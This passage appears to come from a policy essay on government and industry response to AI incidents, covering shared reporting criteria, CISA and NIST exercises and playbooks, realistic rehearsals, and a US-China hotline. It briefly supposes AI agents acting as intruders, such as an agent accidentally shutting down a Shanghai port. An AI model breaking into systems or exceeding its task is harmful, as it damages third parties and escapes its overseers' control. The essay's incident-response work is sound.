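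They left out the attacker's intent because responders can rarely determine it early on, a choice that fits the cyber record well. Governments could therefore warn each other about a dangerous agent months before anyone made a formal accusation. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require countries to report certain diseases whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

The health rules rest on a treaty, though, and governments have still sometimes delayed reporting outbreaks. AI has no equivalent treaty, and the UN's cyber talks show how hard it would be to agree on one. A small group of willing countries could start using common criteria much sooner.

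### Rehearsals

Rehearsals would mainly save time in the first hours, when people are working out whom to call and who can order a shutdown. English hospitals had not rehearsed their response to WannaCry, and those first hours were confused.

CISA held the US government's first AI security exercise with companies on 13 June 2024. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia responding to an imaginary incident. CISA promised a playbook, held a second exercise that autumn and published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, 215 days after the first exercise. The playbook explains what information companies can voluntarily share with CISA and what CISA will do with it.

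The playbook was mainly about cybersecurity threats to AI systems, so it was less useful when the AI system was the intruder. NIST planned to fill part of that gap. Slides from its May 2026 workshop, *AI Incident Management*, list two projects, one on attacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that cover some malfunctions during training and testing and recommend drills. But in November, NIST still listed work on who is responsible for what as a future task.

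*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 specialists, who ranked response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness and sharing incident information second for importance. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's hacking tests. The authors disclose that Irregular could profit from some of the paper's other recommendations.

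An exercise can easily become a meeting where people describe plans that would not work. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky call for realistic, military-style exercises that expose such problems. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) proposes shared criteria for judging whether agencies and companies can act together. To rehearse for an AI accident, organisers could phone a hospital on a Sunday evening and give it a few log lines showing an imaginary intrusion. They would time how long the hospital took to reach every large AI developer, and how long the right developer took to find the run that matched the log and stop it.

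Rehearsals also depend on what the organisers imagine. OpenAI's staff treated the alert of 27 June as a problem they already understood, and practising a familiar incident could have reinforced that mistake. Some exercises should therefore begin with ambiguous evidence and let participants wrongly decide that nothing serious has happened. CISA's staff losses limit how many exercises it can run.

### A line to Beijing

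A direct line between governments would shorten the time when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a port in Shanghai, a US official could call Beijing within hours, name the company and say which internet addresses to block.

A hotline can help states communicate quickly, but it can't make them cooperate. The United States and Russia agreed on a cyber hotline in 2013, using the centres through which they already exchanged messages about nuclear weapons. Obama administration officials used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow about election interference. The message got through, but at about the same time Russian military hackers were targeting election officials in Florida.

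The United States and China have had a defence telephone link since 2008, and in 2015 they agreed to set up a hotline for problems with cybercrime investigations. They also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. None of these arrangements was specifically for AI accidents, and it is unclear whether either government has since created something better. It is also unclear whether either would use the existing arrangements after an AI accident. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary.

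Even if China answered, it might not believe the explanation, because a state could give the same explanation to disguise an attack. The caller could make it more credible by stopping the agent at an announced time and sending enough of the agent's log for China to compare with its own records. The log could reveal some of a company's secrets, so governments should agree in advance on what they would share. The line would cost little, and even a doubtful explanation would give officials a reason to check the evidence before retaliating.

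The UN offers a less sensitive channel, a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents. It opened in May 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. The UN periodically sends test messages to see who replies. Companies cannot use the directory, but a developer that discovered a break-in abroad could ask its own government to send a warning through it.
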